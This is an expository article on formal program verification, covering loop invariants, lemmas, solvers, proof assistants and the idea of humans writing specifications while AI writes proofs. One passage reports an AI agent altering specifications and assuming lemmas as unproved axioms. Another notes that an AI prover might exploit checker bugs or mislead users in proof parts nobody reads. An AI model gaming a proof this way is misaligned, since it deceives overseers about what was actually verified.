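# Invariants, lemmas and refinement layers as specification work in program proofs

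## Specifications, proofs and the proposed division of work

Formal verification of software means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, a precise description of what it should do. Unlike a test, which runs the program on a few inputs, a proof covers every input the specification allows. To get from the specification to a finished proof, somebody has to invent further statements. These describe what stays true on each pass through a loop, what a helper function guarantees, and how the bytes in memory represent an abstract object such as a set or a file. For decades specialists wrote all of these by hand, and few projects could afford it. AI systems can now write many of them, which raises the question of what people must still write, or at least read, themselves.

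### From a program to a formula

The usual notation goes back to 1969, when the British computer scientist Tony Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, proposed a way of attaching claims to a piece of code. A Hoare triple, in today's form {P} program {Q}, means that if P is true when the program starts, Q is true when it ends. P is the precondition, Q is the postcondition, and the two together form the code's contract. A one-line example:

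{x ≥ 0} x := x + 1 {x ≥ 1}

The proof works backwards. Whatever must hold of x after the assignment must hold of x + 1 before it, so one replaces x by x + 1 in the postcondition and shows that the precondition implies the result. Here, that means proving that if x ≥ 0, then x + 1 ≥ 1, a formula of ordinary arithmetic that no longer mentions the program. This formula is a proof obligation, which tool manuals often call a verification condition. The program counts as verified only once a person or tool has proved it. Course notes such as the University of Scranton's *Proof Obligations in Dafny Programs* give similar rules for other constructs. For example, two statements in sequence need an extra assertion between them, which the prover has to come up with.

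Even this one line depends on an assumption about numbers. Hoare considered a toy machine whose only integers are 0, 1, 2 and 3. If its arithmetic wraps around, 3 + 1 is 0, and the triple above is false. The meaning of "+" is therefore as much a part of the claim as the two conditions are. A triple also doesn't guarantee that the program stops, which needs a separate proof. Hoare's worked example divides x by y through repeated subtraction and has no precondition, so its proof is valid even for y = 0, where the loop runs for ever.

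### Solvers and proof assistants

Two families of tools reduce the work of proving thousands of such formulas by hand. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus, a verifier for Rust, generate the proof obligations and pass them to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, typically Z3. The solver automatically searches for values that would make an obligation false. If it can show that none exist, the obligation holds. Otherwise the tool reports an error. According to *VeruSteer* (2026), Verus's error reports give the kind of failure, such as an invariant that does not hold at the end of a loop's body, and its location in the code.

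*Verus* (Lattuada, Hance and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example of a proof that the solver, Z3, cannot complete without a person's help. A function uses a loop to compute the n-th Fibonacci number in 64-bit arithmetic. Its precondition is that fibo(n) fits into 64 bits, where fibo is defined recursively as a mathematical function, and its postcondition is that the result equals fibo(n). Z3 cannot verify the loop without an invariant, which includes the facts that two variables hold fibo(i) and fibo(i − 1) at the start of each pass. It must also rule out overflow. Since the final number fits, the earlier ones fit too, provided that Fibonacci numbers never decrease. Z3 does not find the induction proof of this on its own, so the programmer supplies it as a lemma.

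Proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle sit at the other end of the range. Their users can state almost any property that mathematics can express, but, as Spiwack (2026) writes in *Are we formal proofs yet?*, "you just have to do it all by yourself". Small programs called tactics help build the proof, which then goes to a proof checker. In Lean, the checker is a deliberately small program called the kernel, which accepts a proof only if it follows from the definitions, the axioms and the theorems already proved. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that users don't need to trust the tactics, because whatever the tactics produce must still pass the kernel. The same reasoning applies to an AI prover, an AI system that writes machine-checked proofs together with the invariants and lemmas they need.

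According to the Lean manual, the kernel checks only whether a theorem has a valid proof, not what the theorem means. The manual also puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same category as deliberately deceptive ones. For high-risk cases, it recommends that a person write the theorem in a trusted file. A tool called comparator then checks that the submitted proof establishes exactly that theorem. This amounts to a locked specification, which the prover cannot change without a person's approval.

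The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a checked proof to mean what it seems to mean. For a theorem in Lean, that is mainly the kernel, the logic behind it and the theorem's statement. If the theorem is about a program that people will run, the trusted base also includes the compiler. It is usually larger for Dafny or Verus, since users also rely on the translation into formulas and on the solver.

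### Two kinds of specification

The top-level specification is the statement of required behavior that the system's users rely on, including every definition and assumption it uses. For the Fibonacci function, it consists of the contract and the definition of fibo. If that definition contained a mistake, Verus could still verify a program that computes the wrong numbers.

Real contracts can involve much more. *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents* (Swamy, 2026) describes a verified version of Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm. Its postcondition is, in part, that each computed distance equals the value of a function called sp_dist. A reader therefore has to work out what sp_dist computes, and then what counts as a path and as its weight. An easily overlooked precondition also requires the edge weights to stay within a range, because the code uses a large integer where the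 textbook uses infinity.

An intermediate specification is any other statement about the program that someone devises to prove the top-level one. The best-known kind is the invariant, a property that holds every time execution reaches a given point, for example at the start of each pass of a loop or, in an operating system, between system calls. A lemma is a separately proved statement that a larger proof can use. A helper function's contract lets the proof of the calling code ignore how the helper works, and Hoare already suggested using proved contracts as lemmas in this way. Proofs of large systems often add refinement layers, which are models of the system between the top-level specification and the code. A detailed model refines a more abstract one when the abstract model allows everything the detailed one can do.

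Proof tools are more likely to expose mistakes in lemmas and invariants than in the top-level specification. A sound checker will not accept a proof of a false lemma. If an invariant is too weak, some obligation stays unproved and the tool reports it. But a program can fully satisfy a wrong top-level specification, so that mistake may go unreported.

### People write the specification, an AI writes the proof

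This difference suggests a division of work: people take charge of the specification, where mistakes can go unnoticed, and an AI does the rest. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann made this case in *Prediction* (December 2025). Kleppmann argued that formal verification had stayed rare because, for most systems, the bugs cost less than the proofs that would prevent them. Verifying the operating-system kernel seL4, for instance, had taken 20 person-years. Language models could change this, and proof suits them unusually well. Making things up does little harm because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the AI has to try again. People would no longer need to look at AI-written code, just as they do not look at the machine code that a compiler produces.

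Kleppmann does not expect bug-free software to follow, because the difficulty moves to making sure that the specification captures the properties people care about. Reading and writing specifications still takes expertise, but Kleppmann considers it far easier than writing proofs. AI could also help by translating between specifications and ordinary language. Some subtleties might be lost in translation, but Kleppmann thinks that risk is manageable.

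Kleppmann's claim that it is "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past the checker needs a qualification. In July 2026 the developers of Lean (2026) fixed a kernel bug that could let a malicious program get a proof of any statement accepted, even a false one, and even with comparator in use. A second, independently written checker did not share the bug, but it had previously had a different one that an attacker could have exploited at the same time. Developers can fix such bugs once someone finds them, and the main argument still holds. But the checker's reliability depends on continued maintenance, which is particularly important when the prover is an AI that may stumble on any weakness.

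Some evidence already suggests that the difficulty does move to the specification. *SWE-Proof* (2026) tested AI agents on real software issues. Agents that wrote their own specification and then verified their fix against it did no better as a result. When the researchers gave them a correct specification, the share of issues resolved rose from 85.0% to between 94.0% and 96.2%, depending on the verification tool. Part of that gain probably came from the information in the specification about what the fix should achieve, which is also a reason for people to supply one. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), a report on security software that AI agents wrote and verified, similarly concludes that the largest remaining risk is a specification that does not match the published standard it is meant to capture.

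Kleppmann writes of a specification and a proof but does not mention invariants or lemmas, so by default the AI writes them and no one reads them. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) divides the work just as sharply. It compares auditing 5,000 lines of AI-written code with auditing a 25-line specification and relying on a small proof kernel to check everything else. Those figures illustrate a hoped-for result and are not measurements.

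A group at Microsoft Research proposes a different division of work. Its February 2026 post, "Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming", reports on AI agents that built eight software libraries, with proofs, in the verification languages F* and Pulse. Under this proposal, people remain responsible for the specifications, the high-level design and a few key invariants. *Proofs Promptly*, a later paper from the group (Ioannidis, Swamy and colleagues, 2026), reduces the expert's part further, to describing the problem in ordinary language, reviewing AI-drafted specifications, and "occasionally supplying a key invariant". People may therefore only approve the top-level specification rather than write it, while taking back some of the intermediate work.

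Swamy's follow-up in March tried the more extreme arrangement. Agents produced more than 100,000 lines, and Swamy wrote none of them. By a very rough count, 5,000 lines were specification that somebody had to audit. Swamy calls this one of the method's main advantages, since "one only has to review the specifications". But Swamy also calls auditing specifications perhaps the most important open problem in the field, because agents can prove properties that nobody wanted.

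Spiwack, a specialist in programming languages, set out to write only specifications and leave all the proofs and nearly all the code to an AI. The program was a small SAT solver, which looks for values that make a logical formula true. Its top-level specification was simple, but the specification work also included the main invariant behind the proof, which was about 50 lines long. Spiwack got this invariant wrong at first and had to go back and forth with the agent.

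### The safety case

For ordinary software, the attraction of this approach is lower cost. The Safeguarded AI programme of ARIA, a British public research funder, also argues for it on AI safety grounds. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, its director, Nora Ammann, argues that AI agents can write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, and that people's ability to verify it has not kept up. Ammann proposes letting AI do the hard work of searching for proofs "while the checker stays small and trusted", so that people could use a powerful system's work without having to trust the system itself.

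In its first thesis, in 2024, the programme hoped for agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers". Such agreement now looks less likely in the near term. The programme has since narrowed its ambitions, and funding has shifted towards verification tools, with cybersecurity as the first application. Ammann is explicit that as proof scales up, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people must understand and audit with care. One branch of the programme is about helping them do so. The thesis also concedes that how much AI can contribute still depends on how aligned and reliable it is. This affects the division of work, because a prover that might be working against its users has far more room to mislead them in the parts they do not read.

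### What the proposal assumes

The proposal combines two assumptions, and either could fail without the other.

The checker is the reason to think people can safely leave the intermediate specifications unread, but Spiwack's experience gives some reason for doubt. The agent altered specifications and assumed lemmas as axioms when it should have proved them. When a lemma is assumed as an axiom, the whole result depends on it without proof, so it becomes part of the top-level specification even if nobody notices. Mechanical safeguards can catch both problems, since a locked specification cannot change unseen and Lean can list every axiom behind a theorem. The remaining question is whether a human reader would still find anything that the checker and these safeguards miss.

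The proposal is simplest if people can finish the top-level specification before the proof begins, because they can then lock it and do no more work on it. But *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), which describes verifying the small operating system xv6 with AI agents, reports that changing existing specifications and invariants took longer than any other part of the work. For example, the early specifications of the system calls were too weak to prove that typing "echo hello world" at the console gives the right output. Those specifications are top-level for someone who writes programs on xv6, but intermediate in the proof of the theorem about the console.

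*AuXSpec* (2026) reports a small count relevant to the order of work. It compared a human review of 300 programming problems with the errors found during proof, and identified 14 mistakes in the specifications. Nine were caught only by review, after a theorem had already been proved against the wrong specification. Three were found by both methods, and two passed review and were found only when someone attempted a proof.

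## Loop invariants

Nobody has to invent intermediate assertions for code without loops, because a tool can compute them by applying Hoare's substitution rule to each statement, from the last back to the first. Take two assignments, i := i + 1 followed by s := s + i, and suppose that s = i(i + 1)/2 must hold after them. The tool first replaces s by s + i, which gives s + i = i(i + 1)/2. It then replaces i by i + 1, which gives s + i + 1 = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2 and simplifies to s = i(i + 1)/2. The first formula computed is the assertion needed between the two statements. The last is the weakest precondition, which holds in exactly those starting states from which the code establishes the postcondition. For an if-statement, the tool does the calculation once for each branch and combines the results with the test.

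This method fails on most loops because the number of passes usually depends on the input. If a loop always made three passes, the tool could write out its body three times and substitute through the copies, starting from the last. When the number of passes isn't fixed, there is no last copy to start from. An invariant holds before every pass, so the prover only has to reason about one pass.

### Three conditions

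The following program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n:

```
i := 0; s := 0
while i < n:
    i := i + 1
    s := s + i
```

The precondition is n ≥ 0 and the postcondition is s = n(n + 1)/2. To keep things simple, the variables are mathematical integers, which never overflow. An invariant that proves the postcondition has to meet three conditions:

1. It is true when execution first reaches the loop.
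2. The body preserves it. If the invariant and the test i < n both hold before a pass, the invariant holds again afterwards.
3. It is strong enough at exit. When the test fails, so that i ≥ n, the invariant implies the postcondition.

Furia, Meyer and Velder (2012), in *Loop invariants*, call the first two conditions initiation and consecution. An invariant that meets both is inductive, and one that also meets the third is adequate for the proof. Each condition concerns only code without loops, so a tool can turn it into a formula and pass it to a solver.

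The idea is older than Hoare's rules. Apt and Olderog (2019), in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*, trace it to a 1949 talk in which Alan Turing proposed that the programmer supply "definite assertions" for someone else to check one at a time. Turing's example computed factorials with two nested loops but did not include an invariant for either. Robert Floyd's 1967 method required an assertion in every loop.

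For the summation program, an obvious first candidate for the invariant is the postcondition with n replaced by i, which gives s = i(i + 1)/2. It holds at the start, where both sides are 0, and the calculation at the beginning of this section shows that the loop body preserves it. But it is too weak to prove the postcondition when the loop exits. The state n = 4, i = 7, s = 28 satisfies the candidate, since 7 × 8/2 = 28, and the loop would stop there because 7 is not less than 4, although the postcondition requires s to be 10.

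The program never reaches that state, because i stops at 4. But the candidate invariant doesn't rule it out, and the proof at the exit can use only the invariant and the failed test. Adding i ≤ n to the invariant fixes this. It holds at the start because n ≥ 0, and the body preserves it by incrementing i only when i < n. At the exit, i ≤ n and i ≥ n give i = n, and the postcondition follows.

The new clause is also the only place where the proof needs the precondition. Without n ≥ 0, the clause fails at the start, and the postcondition can fail too. For n = −3, the loop makes no passes and s stays 0, while the formula in the postcondition gives 3. If the precondition had been left out, the failed check on the invariant would have exposed this gap in the top-level specification.

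Furia and colleagues divide the clauses of an invariant into two groups. Essential clauses, such as s = i(i + 1)/2, are weakened forms of the postcondition. Bounding clauses, such as i ≤ n, keep the variables within the range where the essential clauses are useful. Euclid's algorithm finds the greatest common divisor of a and b by repeatedly subtracting the smaller of two numbers from the larger. The essential clause of its invariant is that the two current numbers have the same greatest common divisor as a and b, and the bounding clauses are that both numbers are positive.

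To prove separately that the loop stops, the prover names a quantity that is never negative and gets smaller on every pass. In the summation program, n − i works, because i ≤ n keeps it from going negative. Proving termination can also require a stronger invariant. The invariant x = r + y·q, where q is the quotient and r the remainder, is enough to prove that Hoare's division program gives the right result if it stops. To prove that it does stop, Apt and Olderog assume x ≥ 0 and y > 0 at the start, and add r ≥ 0 and y > 0 to the invariant.

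### True in every reachable state, but not inductive

A property can be true every time execution reaches the loop and still fail the second condition. In the same program, for example, the sum never falls below the counter (s ≥ i), since the values of i and s at the start of successive passes are (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 3), (3, 6) and so on. But a solver checking whether the body preserves this property may return the state i = −5, s = −5. This state satisfies s ≥ i, but one pass leads to i = −4, s = −9, which violates it.

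A state like this is a counterexample to induction. It does not reveal a bug, because i is never negative when the program runs. The check covers every state that satisfies the candidate, reachable or not, because the candidate is the only information available in the proof about which states can occur.

For s ≥ i to hold after a pass, s + i + 1 ≥ i + 1 must hold before it, so s must be at least 0. Adding s ≥ 0 as a clause isn't enough, because a pass that starts with i = −5 and s = 0 ends with s = −4. Adding i ≥ 0 instead works, because it holds at the start, stays true when i goes up by 1, and together with s ≥ i implies s ≥ 0. The combined property, i ≥ 0 and s ≥ i, is an inductive strengthening of s ≥ i.

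The prover often has to state properties that no one asked for. No user of the summation program would request a guarantee that i ≤ n or i ≥ 0, since i is only an internal counter. Each clause was added after a proof attempt failed and a concrete state showed what that attempt had not ruled out. Invariants of whole systems gain clauses in the same way, except that a system call corresponds to a loop iteration.

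The clauses of an invariant cannot always be proved one at a time, each with the help of the earlier ones. Bradley's *Understanding IC3* gives an example in which two variables x and y start at 1, and each pass of the loop simultaneously sets x to x + y and y to y + x. The goal is to prove y ≥ 1, which is not inductive on its own because x might be negative. Nor is x ≥ 0, because y might be negative. The two are inductive together, so the prover has to come up with both before proving either.

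When a check fails, somebody still has to work out why. If the program can reach the state that the solver returned, the program or its specification is wrong. If it can't, the invariant is too weak. Sometimes the invariant is fine but the solver fails to find the proof. Furia and colleagues met this problem when they verified several sorting algorithms with Boogie, an automatic verifier. Because they had defined "sorted" by comparing neighboring elements, the proof of bubble sort, which swaps neighbors, was straightforward, but the proofs of selection sort and insertion sort needed much more guidance. Changing the definition to compare elements at any distance was not enough to fix this.

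Proving even a modest claim about a loop can require an invariant. *Loop assigns, part 3* (Prevosto, 2010), a post on the blog of the C verification platform Frama-C, discusses a loop that overwrites a string with copies of one character. The programmer had only annotated the loop with a list of the memory it may change. The tool could not prove that list correct, because no annotation described what the loop had done so far.

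### What theory allows

No algorithm can find, for every correct program, an invariant together with a proof that it is adequate. Suppose a loop has the postcondition "false", which no state satisfies. A Hoare triple constrains only runs that end, so this loop's triple is true exactly when the loop runs forever. If the algorithm existed, we could run it alongside the loop until either the loop stopped or the algorithm produced a proof that it never would. This would be a general test for whether programs stop, and Turing proved in 1936 that no such test can exist.

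Cook (1978), in *Soundness and Completeness of an Axiom System for Program Verification*, proved that a set of Hoare-style rules is complete "in a certain sense". Apt and Olderog explain that the theorem has two conditions. First, the language of assertions must be expressive, meaning that for every precondition and program, some formula describes exactly the states in which the program can end. Second, the prover may use any true formula of that language without proving it. Under these conditions, Hoare's rules can prove every true triple about programs with while loops. An adequate invariant can therefore always be written down, so the difficulty does not come from a lack of suitable invariants.

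The second condition is unavoidable because no proof system can prove all the true statements of arithmetic. Logicians therefore call the result relative completeness. Cook's original version also covered local variables, but that part needed a correction in 1981. It allowed a new variable to start with a value left by an old one, which made some triples true that the rules could not prove.

Apt and Olderog describe a later, simpler proof that constructs the invariant directly, as the set of all states from which the loop, if it stops, ends with the postcondition true. For the summation program, this invariant is that either i < n and s = i(i + 1)/2, or i ≥ n and s = n(n + 1)/2. It meets all three conditions but is clumsier than the invariant found above.

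This construction is of little practical help. To write the invariant so compactly, one must already know what the loop computes. For a loop that nobody understands, ordinary arithmetic can still express the invariant by encoding an entire run of the program as one number, and a computer can produce the formula automatically. But the formula then amounts to "every run from here that ends, ends correctly", and showing that it holds at the start is the original problem again. The prover needs an invariant whose proof obligations are manageable.

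Whether a program has an adequate invariant also depends on the language of assertions. Many tools search only for linear inequalities joined by "and", and the summation program has no adequate invariant of that form. Such an invariant would have to hold in the correct final states for n = 0 and n = 4, where s is 0 and 10. It would then also hold in the state halfway between them, where n = i = 2 and s = 5, but the correct sum for n = 2 is 3.

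Another problem, with richer languages, is that it is not always possible to test whether the invariant holds in a given state. Blass and Gurevich showed this in *Inadequacy of Computable Loop Invariants*, even for programs with a single loop. Their example has only three variables, all starting at 0, and its basic operations are adding 1, doubling, and halving with rounding down. The loop never stops, but no algorithm can test any invariant that proves this.

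### Filtering guesses: Houdini and Daikon

No method always works, but a tool can safely guess, because the three checks catch any candidate that isn't good enough. *Houdini, an Annotation Assistant for ESC/Java* (Flanagan and Leino, 2000) describes a tool that works this way. ESC/Java checked Java programs for common errors, such as using a null reference, and relied on programmers to annotate their code. Houdini generated the annotations itself. These were preconditions, postconditions and object invariants, but the same procedure works for loops.

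Houdini generates a large set of candidates from simple patterns, such as comparisons between two variables or between a variable and −1, 0 or 1. It then runs the checker on the program with all the candidates in place, deletes those the checker refutes, and repeats until nothing more is refuted. The repetition is necessary because the checker can accept one candidate by assuming another that is false.

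Suppose the candidates for the summation loop are i = 0, i ≤ 1, i ≥ 0, i ≤ n and s ≥ i. All five hold at the start. In the first round, the check assumes all five before a pass, and only i = 0 fails, because i becomes 1. The candidate i ≤ 1 passes this round because i = 0 is assumed, but fails in the second, when i = 0 has been dropped. The other three pass every further check.

The procedure always ends, because each round except the last removes at least one candidate. The result is the unique largest subset of the candidates that the checker accepts. But Houdini can only find invariants that were among the guesses. In this example, it keeps two useful bounds and s ≥ i, but without s = i(i + 1)/2 it cannot prove the postcondition. It also never joins candidates with "or". In Flanagan and Leino's example, a method returns a non-null value unless it has just added a new element. Houdini cannot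 infer this, even if both halves of the statement are candidates. These restrictions keep the growth in the number of rounds proportional to the number of candidates, whereas allowing arbitrary combinations could make it exponential.

On a proprietary program of 36,000 lines, Houdini generated 25,703 candidate annotations, and 31% of them survived. Some of the survivors were trivial, such as the claim that an array's length is at least −1. The annotations cut the number of warnings from 3,615 to 774 under optimistic assumptions about the libraries the program used, but only from 3,679 to 2,037 under pessimistic ones. The run took 62 hours. Inspecting 100 of the remaining warnings took another nine hours and turned up three real errors. ESC/Java missed some errors by design, so its acceptance of a candidate did not prove the candidate correct.

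Starting from the postcondition can yield better candidates. Furia and Meyer's earlier tool, gin-pink, generates variants of the postcondition and uses Boogie to check which are invariants. For the summation loop, replacing n by i would give one such variant. Furia and colleagues suggest combining this approach with automatic analysis of the program text, which finds bounding clauses easily but tends to miss the essential ones.

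Daikon gets its candidate invariants from running the program. As Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues (2001) describe in *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution*, it records the values of variables at chosen points, such as the start of each pass of a loop. It then tests a fixed list of patterns, including constants, ranges, orderings and linear equations, on every variable, pair and triple of variables. Daikon drops a candidate at the first recorded state that violates it and reports those that survive enough tests.

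To test Daikon, Ernst and colleagues used small programs from a textbook by David Gries, who had derived each program together with its specification and invariants. Daikon found every formally stated precondition, postcondition and loop invariant in the two chapters they tried. One of the programs adds up the N elements of an array B. After 100 runs on random arrays, Daikon also reported that N equals the length of B, which Gries's top-level specification assumed but did not state. If N were smaller, the program would add up only part of the array.

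Daikon also reported that N lies between 7 and 13, but only because every test array had 7 to 13 elements. It no longer reported this with a different set of tests. Test runs alone cannot show that a property holds for all inputs, so someone still has to prove whatever Daikon reports. Even a property that holds for all inputs may not be inductive, as s ≥ i shows. Like Houdini, Daikon is also limited by its list of patterns. The list in the 2001 paper has no quadratic equations, so Daikon would not produce s = i(i + 1)/2. It does better on the array program because it treats the sum of an array as an additional variable.

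The two approaches work well together. Flanagan and Leino built a prototype that first runs the program and throws out any candidate invariant that a run violates, which leaves far fewer for the slower checker to test.

### Using the counterexamples: ICE and IC3

Houdini uses a counterexample only to delete a candidate, while other methods use it to choose what to try next. *ICE* (Garg, Löding and colleagues, 2014) proposed doing this with two components, a learner and a teacher. The learner receives only a collection of example states and proposes a simple formula that fits them. The teacher has the program and a solver, and checks the three conditions. If the formula fails at the start of the loop, the teacher returns a state that the invariant must include; if it fails at the exit, it returns one that the invariant must exclude, such as n = 4, i = 7, s = 28.

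In the remaining case, the loop body does not preserve the formula, and the solver returns a state that satisfies it and a successor that violates it. For s ≥ i, these could be i = −5, s = −5 and i = −4, s = −9. This pair does not determine whether the invariant should exclude the first state or include the second. Many earlier methods picked one arbitrarily, and a wrong choice could rule out every simple invariant or prevent the search from terminating. In ICE, the teacher passes on the pair with the requirement that an invariant containing the first state must also contain the second. The learner can still exclude both, for example by adding i ≥ 0. The name stands for examples, counter-examples and implications.

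Garg and colleagues show why single states are not enough to learn a loop invariant. In their example, a loop scans a 100-element array that has a 1 at some position p, and sets j to 1 when it finds a 1. The right invariant is that j = 1 whenever i > p. From a few runs and some forbidden final states, a learner might instead propose that j = 1 whenever i > 50. This fits all the examples, but the loop body doesn't preserve it. If p = 25, it allows a state where i = 50 and j = 0, and the next pass can set i to 51 and leave j at 0. The learner can detect the error only from that pair of states.

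If there are finitely many possible formulas, a learner whose proposals are always consistent with the examples never proposes the same formula twice, so it eventually finds a correct one if one exists. Garg and colleagues designed learners with the same guarantee for some infinite families, including "and"/"or" combinations of numerical constraints. But if the chosen family contains no adequate invariant, the learner cannot find one. The teacher also needs the solver to be able to decide each check.

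Bradley's IC3 builds an invariant clause by clause. It was designed for hardware, where a state is a fixed number of bits. It maintains a series of sets F₀, F₁, …, Fₖ. The set F₀ contains the starting states. Each later set Fᵢ contains every state that the system can reach in at most i steps, and usually many unreachable ones too. The search then proceeds as follows:

- IC3 checks whether any state in the last set can lead in one step to a violation of the property.
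- If such a state exists, it is a counterexample to induction, and IC3 looks for a clause that excludes it. The clause must hold at the start, and a step from the current set must preserve it. If no such clause exists, a predecessor of the state is in the way, and IC3 deals with that predecessor first, using an earlier set. If the predecessors lead all the way back to a starting state, the property is false, and IC3 has found a run that violates it.
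- If no such state exists, IC3 adds a new set to the series and carries forward every clause that it can show still holds one step later. Once two neighboring sets are equal, no step leads out of them. They are then an inductive strengthening of the property, and the proof is complete.

Excluding counterexamples one by one would take far too long, so IC3 looks for a clause that excludes many at once. Suppose the summation program stores each variable in 8 bits and the counterexample is again i = −5, s = −5. IC3 starts with the requirement that at least one bit differ from this state, then tries to shorten it. Here it can require only that the sign bit of i be 0. This clause means i ≥ 0 and excludes half of all states. It holds at the start, and the loop body preserves it because i never goes above n and so cannot overflow.

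IC3 carries clauses forward in groups, so it can also find clauses that are inductive only together, like x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 1 in Bradley's example. An earlier algorithm by Bradley handled that case by assuming the property while proving the new clause, but this approach failed for a similar loop with three variables.

On a system with finitely many states, IC3 in principle always finishes, either with an inductive strengthening or, as Bradley's original paper, *SAT-Based Model Checking without Unrolling*, puts it, with "a counterexample trace". In practice it can run out of time. Some clauses are too specific to carry forward, and other methods often find bugs faster. A program with unbounded integers or data structures has infinitely many states, so the guarantee no longer applies. The clauses must then come from a richer language, and someone must again choose which formulas to consider. Fan,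 Yu and colleagues (2026) leave most of that choice to a language model in LimICE, a tool that combines IC3's clause-by-clause approach with the counterexamples of ICE. A solver checks each clause the model proposes.

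## Lemmas and contracts of helper functions

A recursive function has no loop to attach an invariant to, but a true statement about it can likewise be too weak to prove by induction. Reversing a list is a standard example. In the definitions below, [] is the empty list, x :: xs is the list that starts with x and continues with the list xs, and ++ joins two lists.

```
rev([])      = []
rev(x :: xs) = rev(xs) ++ [x]

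rev_acc([], ys)      = ys
rev_acc(x :: xs, ys) = rev_acc(xs, x :: ys)
```

The function rev is easy to understand but slow, because each step traverses a list to append one element. The faster rev_acc moves elements one by one onto the front of a second list, the accumulator, and a compiler can turn it into a loop. A natural top-level specification for rev_acc is that it agrees with rev when the accumulator starts empty: rev_acc(xs, []) = rev(xs).

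### A goal too weak for induction

To prove a statement about all lists by induction, we prove it for [] and then for x :: xs, assuming that it holds for xs (the induction hypothesis). Here the case of [] is immediate, but in the other case the hypothesis doesn't apply, because one step of the program turns rev_acc(x :: xs, []) into rev_acc(xs, [x]) and the hypothesis only covers rev_acc(xs, []). For example, rev_acc([1, 2], []) becomes rev_acc([2], [1]), but the hypothesis only gives us the value of rev_acc([2], []).

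*Theory Itrev*, a worked example for Isabelle, uses this failure to introduce a rule of thumb: before starting an induction, replace constants in the goal by variables. Doing so mechanically gives rev_acc(xs, ys) = rev(xs), which is false, since rev_acc([2], [1]) is [2, 1] and rev([2]) is [2]. The correct generalization also accounts for what was already in the accumulator:

rev_acc(xs, ys) = rev(xs) ++ ys

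Now the induction works. One step of rev_acc turns rev_acc(x :: xs, ys) into rev_acc(xs, x :: ys), which equals rev(xs) ++ (x :: ys) by the induction hypothesis with x :: ys as the accumulator. The right-hand side of the goal is (rev(xs) ++ [x]) ++ ys, and the two lists are equal if ++ is associative.

The hypothesis has to hold for every accumulator, because the induction step uses it for x :: ys rather than ys. In Isabelle the user has to ask for this, as *Faster Smarter Proof by Induction in Isabelle/HOL* (2020) shows with the same example. The one-line goal about a two-line function therefore needs three lemmas: the general statement, the associativity of ++, and xs ++ [] = xs, which takes us from the general statement back to the original goal. The last two each need an induction of their own.

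If we rewrite rev_acc as a loop, the general statement becomes the invariant that, at the start of each pass, rev(xs) ++ ys is the reverse of the original list. Strengthening the goal, like strengthening an invariant, gives us more to prove but helps because we can also assume more.

Generalizing a goal can easily produce a false statement. Bundy (1999), in *The Automation of Proof by Mathematical Induction*, gives the example of proving that sorting a list twice has the same effect as sorting it once, or sort(sort(l)) = sort(l). Replacing sort(l) with a new variable k gives sort(k) = k, which is false for any unsorted list. Testing a few small values, such as [2, 1], exposes most false generalizations, because they are "rarely false in any subtle way". Adding a condition sometimes makes the statement true. Here, sort(k) = k holds if k is already sorted, and this weaker statement still implies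 the original goal once one has proved that sort produces sorted lists.

### From a stuck proof to a lemma

When a loop invariant check fails, a solver can often return a concrete state that shows why. The failed reversal proof has no such counterexample, because it stops at rev_acc(xs, [x]) = rev(xs) ++ [x], which is true for all lists. Someone has to work out from the formula which fact is missing.

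ACL2 is a theorem prover for programs written in a dialect of Lisp. Kaufmann and Moore (2023), in *Advances in ACL2 Proof Debugging Tools*, write that its users generally have many failed proof attempts, and that the key technique for debugging them is known as "the method". Users read the formulas at which the prover stopped, which the manual calls checkpoints. ACL2's *The Method* advises them to confirm, wherever the prover starts an induction, that the formula is true and strong enough for an inductive proof.

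The ACL2 manual page *Getting rid of unnecessary specificity* works through a checkpoint with five hypotheses about three lists, A, B and C. One hypothesis is that every element after the first in A also occurs in B, and another is that not all of these elements occur in B ++ C. The two contradict each other, so the checkpoint is true, but ACL2 fails to prove it. The missing lemma is that if all elements of a list a occur in b, they also occur in b ++ c. It omits irrelevant details, such as the first element of A being an integer. The page recommends a slightly more general lemma that also covers the case where all the elements occur in c.

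ACL2's *Reading post-induction key checkpoints* explains that if a subgoal left over from an induction is false, the original conjecture is false too, and the user should fix it instead of looking for lemmas. Every such subgoal has the original formula as its conclusion, so if the formula held for all values, the subgoal would too. When all the subgoals are true but useful hypotheses seem to be missing, ACL2 may have chosen the wrong induction.

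Attempts to automate the discovery of lemmas go back to the 1970s and the Boyer-Moore prover, from which ACL2 descends. The prover's main heuristic was to replace a repeated term with a variable. Johansson illustrates it in *Lemma Discovery for Induction* with insertion sort, which sorts all but the first element of a list and then inserts that element in the right place. To prove that the result is sorted, one must show that if insertionSort(xs) is sorted, then insert(x, insertionSort(xs)) is sorted as well. Replacing both occurrences of insertionSort(xs) with a variable gives the lemma that the proof needs: if ys is sorted, then insert(x, ys) is sorted. But the heuristic too often produced useless or false conjectures, and the later provers in this family came to rely on users for lemmas.

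*Productive use of failure in inductive proof* (Ireland and Bundy, 1996) describes a more systematic way to learn from a failed attempt. The method builds on rippling, a strategy for the step case of an induction. The goal in that case looks like the induction hypothesis with a few extra pieces, such as the added element x. Rippling marks these pieces and allows only rewriting that moves them to the outside of the formula or into a position where the hypothesis has a variable that can absorb them. Because successful attempts all follow this pattern, a program can tell how a failed one departs from it. For each kind of failure, a procedure called a critic proposes a repair.

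In the reversal example, x would have to move into the accumulator, but the hypothesis has the constant [] there. Ireland and Bundy's *Extensions to a Generalization Critic for Inductive Proof* calls such a constant a blockage term. The critic replaces it with an unknown expression containing a new variable, also adds the variable to the other side of the equation, and fills in the unknown parts during the new proof attempt.

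They tested an extended version of this critic on a conjecture another research group had failed to prove by hand. The conjecture states that applying a function to every element of a list gives the same result as splitting the list into chunks, processing each chunk and joining the results. The program that splits the list starts with a counter at 1 and an empty chunk, and both constants block the proof. The critic replaced each constant with a variable and found the right generalization without help.

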